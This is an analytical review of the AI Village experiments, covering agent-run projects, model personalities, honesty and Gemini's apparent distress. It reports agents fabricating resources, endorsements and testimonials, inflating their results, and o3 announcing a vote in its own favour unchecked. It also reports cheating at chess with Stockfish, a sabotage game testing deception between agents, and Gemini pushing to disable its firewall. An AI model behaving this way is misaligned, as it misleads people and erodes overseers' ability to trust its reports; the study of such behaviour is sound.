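I'd put it this way: "AI-organized" is fair for the story, the invitations and the search for a host, and generous for the rest.

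Staff chose the kind of venue and provided someone to stream the event. Visitors taught the agents how to share a working link to the sign-up form. One LessWrong reader objected that help from the AI safety community spoils the test, because the interesting question is whether agents can win over strangers. AI Digest mostly agreed, but said that turning to sympathetic people is a sensible strategy if the agents think of it themselves.

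Afterwards, Claude Opus 4 was trying to order cheese pizza without a credit card when a running group nearby gave the audience its leftover cheese pizzas. An attendee had to tell Claude that it hadn't ordered them. Someone who read only the agents' logs could easily have counted the pizza as a success.

### An experiment without a condition

In September 2025, with the chat closed to visitors, six agents had 30 hours over two weeks to design, run and write up an experiment on people. They chose to study how much people trust recommendations from an AI. AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment* describes a design that varied three features, two with three versions each and one with two, for a total of 18 conditions. Using each condition in five scenarios made 90 variations. The agents calculated that they needed 126 participants, or seven per condition.

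In *Research Robots*, Tekofsky considers this a good design that the agents could not carry out, since it required rooms, appointments and money. Staff sent the agents three messages to stop them from misleading participants with promises of payment, confidentiality and ethics approval. The staff also suggested recruiting through Twitter, email and human helpers, and paid for a survey account when they learned that the free one allowed only ten responses.

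Thirty-nine people took part. Claude Opus 4.1 had asked for the last digit of each person's birth year to assign people to conditions, but the survey never assigned them, so there were no groups to compare. Even if it had, each condition would have had only about two people.

Tekofsky concludes that the agents could design a good experiment but could only carry out a bad one. She blames their poor situational awareness, because they lost the experimental condition while cutting the plan down to something they could do. She also credits most of the success to recruitment methods that staff suggested. The log only partly supports this, since Claude Opus 4.1's emails to more than 25 professors brought in almost nobody.

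Agents have since done much better at research that stays on a computer. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes a twelve-week study in which 936 agents, run by 35 laboratories, produced 936 studies with code and data. Nearly a third of the 62 agents in the first laboratory openly corrected their own claims before publishing. Maier concludes that the agents were reliable checkers when they ran the code but had few new ideas, which is nearly the reverse of Tekofsky's verdict. The tasks differed as much as the models did, since the later agents could check a result by running a program and didn't have to persuade strangers to fill in a survey.

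### What improved during 2025

Tekofsky's review covers 16 goals and 19 models between April and December 2025. She finds that the later models made things up less, stayed on task longer and needed less help. After the chat closed, the agents sold $200 of merchandise, and Claude Opus 4.5 gained 98 newsletter subscribers in a week.

Tekofsky's best evidence compares models that worked on the same goal at the same time. Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 chess matches and made 18 exhibits for a digital museum, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet played 8 matches and made 8 exhibits. These figures measure pace rather than quality, but both models faced the same task and the same public. Her comparison of OpenAI's models is weaker. She writes that GPT-5.2 had not shown o3's habits of inventing resources and abandoning goals for spreadsheets, but OpenAI released GPT-5.2 only in December, so it had far less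 time to show them.

Late-2025 agents still became less effective after finishing the most obvious tasks, and they still made false claims to outsiders. In the chess tournament, the only agents to win by checkmate had used the chess program Stockfish to pick their moves. The agents' situational awareness changed but did not clearly improve. Early agents sometimes planned to attend events in person, as if they were human, while later ones more often assumed that they were in a test or a simulation. In 2026, GPT-5.4 found a new form of busywork, repeatedly searching the Village's history.

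### Is the Village worth funding?

Kokotajlo guessed that people who fund AI safety should give the Village about $4 million a year. He compares the Village to pictures that successive versions of an image generator made from the same prompt, which convey progress better than any score. More broadly, he hopes that people outside the AI companies will see how capable agents are becoming and how poorly anyone understands them, and will press for more caution.

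Critics replied that AI already has plenty of hype, that an entertaining demonstration could help companies raise money, and that showing where agents fail could help developers improve them. One commenter put the proposed sum at 4% of what the field spends on alignment and thought that far too much. The commenter argued that funders should pay for advocacy directly if the aim is to build support for slowing AI down.

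Kokotajlo thinks the companies already have so much hype that the Village adds little to it. He takes more seriously the risk that the Village helps developers, but says this risk applies equally to other organizations that test AI systems. He doesn't think the answer is to hide what AI can do. A critic replied that the danger comes from tests that developers can easily repeat and train their models to pass.

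The two charity drives are relevant to both sides of this argument. Kokotajlo's comparison works because the prompt stays the same, but when AI Digest repeated the fundraising goal, the public, the rules and the charity had all changed. Better models raised less money, so the total is a poor measure of progress and would also be a poor target for developers.

The reports could also mislead people in the other direction. Someone who reads only about the imaginary mailing list may decide that agents are useless, and Kokotajlo admits that others may find them so endearing that they stop worrying. Readers' impressions depend heavily on which episodes Tekofsky picks and how she tells them. AI Digest lists her as leading its distribution and outreach, so attracting readers is part of her job. Becker thinks the Village's main value is scientific and that its staff may be wrong to treat it mainly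 as a communications project.

AI Digest's evidence of its influence is mostly about reach, such as 1.6 million views of its Twitter posts in a year. Tekofsky told Kokotajlo that people with no interest in AI mainly respond that the Village makes AI feel real. Neither shows that readers form more accurate expectations, which is one of AI Digest's stated aims. AI Digest could test this by asking people to predict how the agents will do on their next goal, then comparing the predictions of those who have read its reports with those of people who haven't. Its parent charity, Sage, already makes forecasting tools.

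## Comparing the models: personality, honesty and Gemini's apparent distress

Tekofsky uses "personality" to mean patterns in what a model does and how it describes itself. In the Thing of Things interview *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, she compares her approach to psychology, which predicts what people will do without seeing inside their heads. She leaves the study of a model's internal computations to interpretability research. So when she calls o3 manipulative, she means that it behaves in ways an observer would call manipulative in a person.

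In *Approaching the AI Event Horizon?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution recorded in February 2026, Tekofsky attributed an agent's personality partly to the model's own tendencies and partly to the history the agent writes into its memory. Her portraits describe the mixture of the two.

### Portraits of the model families

In *The Persona-lities of the AI Village* (September 2025), Tekofsky described the personalities of 11 models from four companies, treating each company's models as a family. She was inspired by Anthropic's work on "persona vectors", patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to traits such as flattery or a tendency to hallucinate. She based her descriptions on watching the models and did not measure these patterns.

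The Claudes kept working at whatever goal they had. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the slowest and steadiest, and Tekofsky compared the others to it. Claude Opus 4 contributed the most but inflated its results twofold or more. OpenAI's models had less in common, apart from a tendency to use spreadsheets. o3 stood out for its fabrications, which by then included a phone and merchandise sales, and for a spreadsheet of 856 rows. Gemini 2.5 Pro alternated between despair and perseverance. It also tried more tools than the others and got some surprising results, such as the Village's first podcast. Grok 4 had been there for only a week and struck Tekofsky as bland.

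Tekofsky compared the models' personalities again after the 2026 charity drive. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still had a flair for marketing, and Claude Opus behaved much like Sonnet but wrote far more. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, joined in the last days and mainly picked up the group's bad habits. In her interviews earlier that year, she had said the GPT-5 models had flatter personalities than their predecessors, and that DeepSeek-V3.2's was flatter still.

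Tekofsky's description of the Claude models has held up over several generations, which is decent evidence that something in Anthropic's training produces the personality she describes. Her description of OpenAI's models has held up less well, and by early 2026 she was describing them as all over the place.

### What belongs to the model

Some of what looks like a model's personality comes from outside the model. Opus 4 spent part of the merchandise contest talking like a fantasy villain. When a reader asked what had prompted something so specific, AI Village replied that it was a visitor's idea.

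The notes an agent keeps in memory steer it much as instructions would, but more slowly. Tekofsky imagines an agent that has recorded 37 interface errors. When it misclicks again, it expects a 38th, and a human's correction adds only one note against those 37. The agents also influence each other and tend to praise whatever they hear. Their tools differ too. DeepSeek-V3.2 works only in text, so it can't build up a history of misclicks.

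Removing an agent's history is the best way to isolate the traits of its underlying model. AI Digest can start a side village in which every agent has an empty memory, and Tekofsky used one to find out why o3 made so much up. She asked each model to open a Twitter account. The Claudes declined on ethical grounds or got stuck on a bot-detection test, while GPT-5 kept going. o3 offered a made-up username and password. In the main Village's records, she found that o3 would create placeholder data, forget that it was a placeholder and then defend it as real. o3's tendency to make things up is the best-supported trait in any of her portraits, because it appeared without any history and she found a mechanism for it.

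The side village also showed how much an agent's history can matter. Agents with long memories sometimes do things that fresh copies refuse to, and Tekofsky doesn't know why. In July 2026, AI Village's *AIs finetune their own leader* raised a similar puzzle when it examined what kind of leader agents would create if they could train one. The agents settled for little more than a tool for handing out tasks, although separate copies of two of the models argued against micromanagement. Tekofsky couldn't tell from a single run whether this choice reflected a preference or drift.

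Asking the agents about themselves doesn't help much in comparing their personalities. When they had to complete as many personality tests as possible, the Claudes decided on a personality first and answered to match it. OpenAI's models rushed through with neutral answers. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro consulted its memory of what it had done. The same questionnaire therefore measured something different in each family, so nobody could compare the scores the way Tekofsky compared those of Battlefield players.

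### Counting words

In *The AI Village in Numbers* (September 2025), Tekofsky applied standard measures of language to 24 weeks of chat from 12 agents. She measured emotional tone with VADER, a list of words with positive and negative scores.

| Measure | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Hours in the Village | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (286) | o4-mini (2) |
| Words per message | GPT-4.1 | Grok 4 |
| Positive sentiment | GPT-4o and o1 | Grok 4 |
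| Negative sentiment | Grok 4 | GPT-4o |
| Words per sentence | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Slang and filler words | o4-mini | GPT-5 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the most in total, but Tekofsky points out that how much an agent wrote depended mostly on the speed of its company's service and on AI Digest's software. The rankings also compare two hours of o4-mini with 286 hours of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Tekofsky compared vocabulary more carefully, accounting for how much each agent wrote. Agents repeat themselves more as they write more, so the share of distinct words falls as the total grows. She plotted that share against the total, and only o3 was clearly off the curve. It had also won the most debates in the Village and won games of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate and betray each other. Its vocabulary may be linked to these wins, but the evidence comes from one model.

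She noticed that OpenAI's models led on vocabulary (o3), cheerfulness (GPT-4o) and formality (GPT-5), while Anthropic's got more done. Half of the 12 agents were OpenAI's, so she put the chance of three OpenAI wins at 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. That is too low. GPT-5 counts as the most formal partly because it came last for slang, so an agent could win from either end of a scale. If all models are equally likely to come first or last, the chance that OpenAI has at least one of the two places is

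1 − (6/12 × 5/11) ≈ 77%

and the chance of this happening on three independent measures is about 46%. She also chose the three after seeing the results. A pattern that luck would produce about half the time needs no further explanation, and Tekofsky herself allows that it may be spurious.

### What the agents told people

In *What Do We Tell the Humans?* (November 2025), Tekofsky examined about 300 emails that four Claude agents tried to send over two weeks. Some promoted a tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits, which the agents had built when their goal was to reduce global poverty, and the others promoted a word puzzle. Most of the emails contained falsehoods, though she gives no exact count and doesn't say how she classified the statements. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. AI Digest has since told them not to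 send unsolicited email.

Only one charity, Heifer International, answered the poverty emails, and it turned the agents down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the others that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool. The claim grew over dozens of emails, until Heifer was supposedly deploying the tool around the world. Claude Opus 4.1 had received its own rejection and understood it. Its notes contained both the rejection and Sonnet's version, but it used Sonnet's version in its emails.

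Most of the agents wrote accurate puzzle emails at first but began adding false claims after five to ten messages, and not because of a similar misreading. They wrote that teachers used the game in class and that healthcare organizations had adopted it, and they included testimonials from players who didn't exist.

Tekofsky would consider it a "smoking gun" for a lie if an agent stated in its reasoning that it intended to lie and then did so. She and her colleagues had not noticed a case of this among 16 models. She calls the emails self-serving falsehoods, meaning that the agent should have known better and the error helped its case. She leaves readers to decide whether they were lies.

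A model can deceive without writing down an intention to, so the lack of a written intention doesn't prove much. The reasoning behind one set of invented user numbers is more revealing. The agent wrote only "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance". It was working out what a promotional email should contain and didn't consider whether the numbers were real. That looks more like indifference to the truth than a mistake or a plan to deceive, and a better memory wouldn't fix it.

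o3 wrote none of these emails, but its falsehoods often kept it in charge. While the agents were organizing their event, people in the chat asked for a public vote on whether o3 should go on leading. o3 announced a result in its own favour without checking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet looked, and 9 of the 13 votes were against o3.

Tekofsky calls Gemini 2.5 Pro the most honest agent so far, partly because all seven of its emails were truthful. But the Claudes averaged about 75 emails each, and most of them began making false claims at about the point where Gemini stopped. GPT-5 also sent seven emails and invented endorsements, which is some evidence in Gemini's favour. The ranking also depends on the kind of honesty considered. In August 2026, AI Village reported that Gemini models casually make up data and that OpenAI's models have cheated at games, but that it had never caught a Claude cheating.

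Tekofsky also suggests that situational awareness falls as hallucination rises. o3 fits this pattern, since it invented a phone and then offered to call venues. But an imaginary phone is both a hallucination and a mistake about the agent's own situation, so the two traits overlap by definition. Other agents fit badly. Gemini wrote truthful emails but badly misunderstood its own computer, and the Claudes invented endorsements but were the most effective agents in the Village. With so few agents, a neat pattern could also arise by chance. If the two traits were unrelated, the rankings of four agents on them would still be exact opposites one time in 24.

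In *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* (March 2026), Tekofsky used a game of sabotage to explore whether agents can deceive each other when they set out to. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded, each on its second try. The saboteur was chosen at random, so some models never played that role.

### Gemini's troubles, 2025–2026

Gemini 2.5 Pro was having trouble by June 2025. According to AI Digest's *Holiday*, a log written by a Claude model, Gemini accidentally posted its password on Twitter while asking for technical support. Twitter suspended the account, and Gemini spent three days debugging its web browser.

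The merchandise contest came next. Gemini later wrote an account of it, which AI Village staff published with corrections as *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*. The account describes a "Publish" button that didn't respond, a paint program that kept opening and a folder Gemini couldn't reach. On day 99 of the Village, Gemini published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI". Most of the bugs were its own misclicks, though staff confirm one real fault in the software for typing commands. Gemini had emailed the help desk before publishing the plea, and ignored the reply.

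Two people stepped in the next day, restarted the computer and explained that Gemini was clicking in the wrong places. Gemini finished the contest with four sales and, by its own account, $22 in profit. It also recalled racing to list its T-shirt with a day to go, though it had uploaded the shirt with five days left.

Gemini's apparent distress barely shows in Tekofsky's word counts. Over the whole period, Gemini scored only slightly higher than o3 on negative sentiment, and lower than Claude Opus 4.1. Its scores peak around 15 July, and she connects the peak with the plea, but by the Village's numbering of days the plea went out on about 9 July. Unless the graph groups several days together, the peak came after the rescue.

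For a while Gemini's notes included an instruction never to get discouraged, but it kept reporting bugs and persuaded the other agents that their computers were broken too. Staff grew sceptical, and when the agents asked for help finding a lost spreadsheet, they assumed the agents had imagined it. The file did exist, but o3 had forgotten to name it.

Christine Kozobarich and Ophira Horwitz continue the story in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* (February 2026). Both are outside observers and say their field notes are far from rigorous. Gemini led the other agents in a week of debugging, and they "documented" 26 bugs. In December 2025 staff explained that the problems were mainly user error, which Gemini recorded in its memory as "The Great Misinterpretation". During a chess tournament it reported more bugs. Because it was the last day, staff suggested workarounds, and Gemini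 called their behaviour "deeply disappointing" and quit. The Claudes gradually adopted its view, and at one point the agents convinced themselves that staff hadn't spoken to them for two months.

In 2026 Gemini wrote a "Hostile Environment Manifesto", in which it claimed "irrefutable proof" of an intelligent adversary working through the system. This time staff asked the other agents to help. Tekofsky describes the nine-minute exchange that followed in AI Village's *Saving Gemini* (July 2026). Gemini wanted to dismantle its computer's firewall, which two GPT models strongly advised against. Claude Sonnet 4.6 told it that the adversary wasn't real, and Gemini 3.5 Flash suggested playing a game instead. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed that everyone was ganging up on Gemini and proposed that they wait for an answer. Gemini took the advice, left the firewall alone, stopped using an obsolete tool and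 found that everything worked.

A week later, Gemini still had the correction in its memory and was accepting the Village's goals again. It was no better at achieving them, and it had gone back to describing its misclicks as bugs.

AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a page summarized by a Claude model, gave a less cheerful version in November 2026. It says Gemini retracted its theory when its own tests disproved it, and that the retraction "didn't hold for long". The two accounts differ on what caused the recovery, and perhaps on how long it lasted. By then Gemini had written several novels and more than 4,400 poems, and it still blamed its tools before checking them.

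### Style, memory or suffering

Gemini's prose is dramatic even when little is at stake. In November it described some rejected code in its memory as "a story of transformation forged in public failure". Gemini 3 Pro, which has a separate memory, called managing its inbox a "war of attrition". Tekofsky says that people outside the Village also run into a sad Gemini 2.5. This suggests a writing habit that comes from training. The habit can still affect what Gemini does, because an agent that describes itself as besieged will read that description before its next step.

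Memory better explains why the trouble lasts. The clearest case is Gemini 3.1 during the 2026 charity drive. It kept a long list of discussion threads to avoid, so as to prevent "context collapse within the simulation". Tekofsky traced the list back to a sensible note saying that the agents were only talking to themselves in those threads. Gemini added the idea of danger when it condensed its notes. Tekofsky could compare the notes before and after, so this is stronger evidence than an impression of character. The Claudes also condense their notes and fail at things, but they didn't believe in a hostile system until Gemini persuaded them. Memory seems to preserve and exaggerate a tendency that the model already has.

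AI Digest could test this by swapping the models' notes. If a Claude model that starts with Gemini's notes soon writes manifestos, the notes matter most. If Gemini starts with a Claude model's notes and is desperate again within weeks, the model matters most.

Neither result would show whether Gemini suffers. That depends on whether it has experiences, or interests that can be harmed, and a model trained on human writing could produce a convincing cry for help without either. Its visible reasoning doesn't show whether it suffers either. In early 2026 the reasoning of both Gemini models turned breezy, with phrases like "easy peasy", while their messages stayed as aggrieved as before. Kozobarich and Horwitz suspect that a smaller model was rewriting the reasoning before anyone saw it. If so, the calm tone is no better evidence of Gemini's state than the despairing one.

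In its August 2026 post, AI Village went further and said that a "despair state" had pushed Gemini into misalignment. This claim about cause could be true even if Gemini didn't feel the despair. To support it, researchers would need evidence of despair other than the behaviour itself, perhaps an internal pattern like the ones Anthropic looked for.

Tekofsky doesn't commit to any one of the three readings. She attributes the failures to misclicks and their buildup to memory, and she regards the sadness as a fairly stable trait of Gemini 2.5. She says she doesn't know what goes on inside the model. Even so, she told Thing of Things that a "very tortured Gemini" is "a concern in itself", which takes the possibility of suffering seriously without asserting it. Acting on that concern has taken little extra effort so far, because staff would have had reason to restart the computer and correct the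 notes even if they were certain that Gemini felt nothing.
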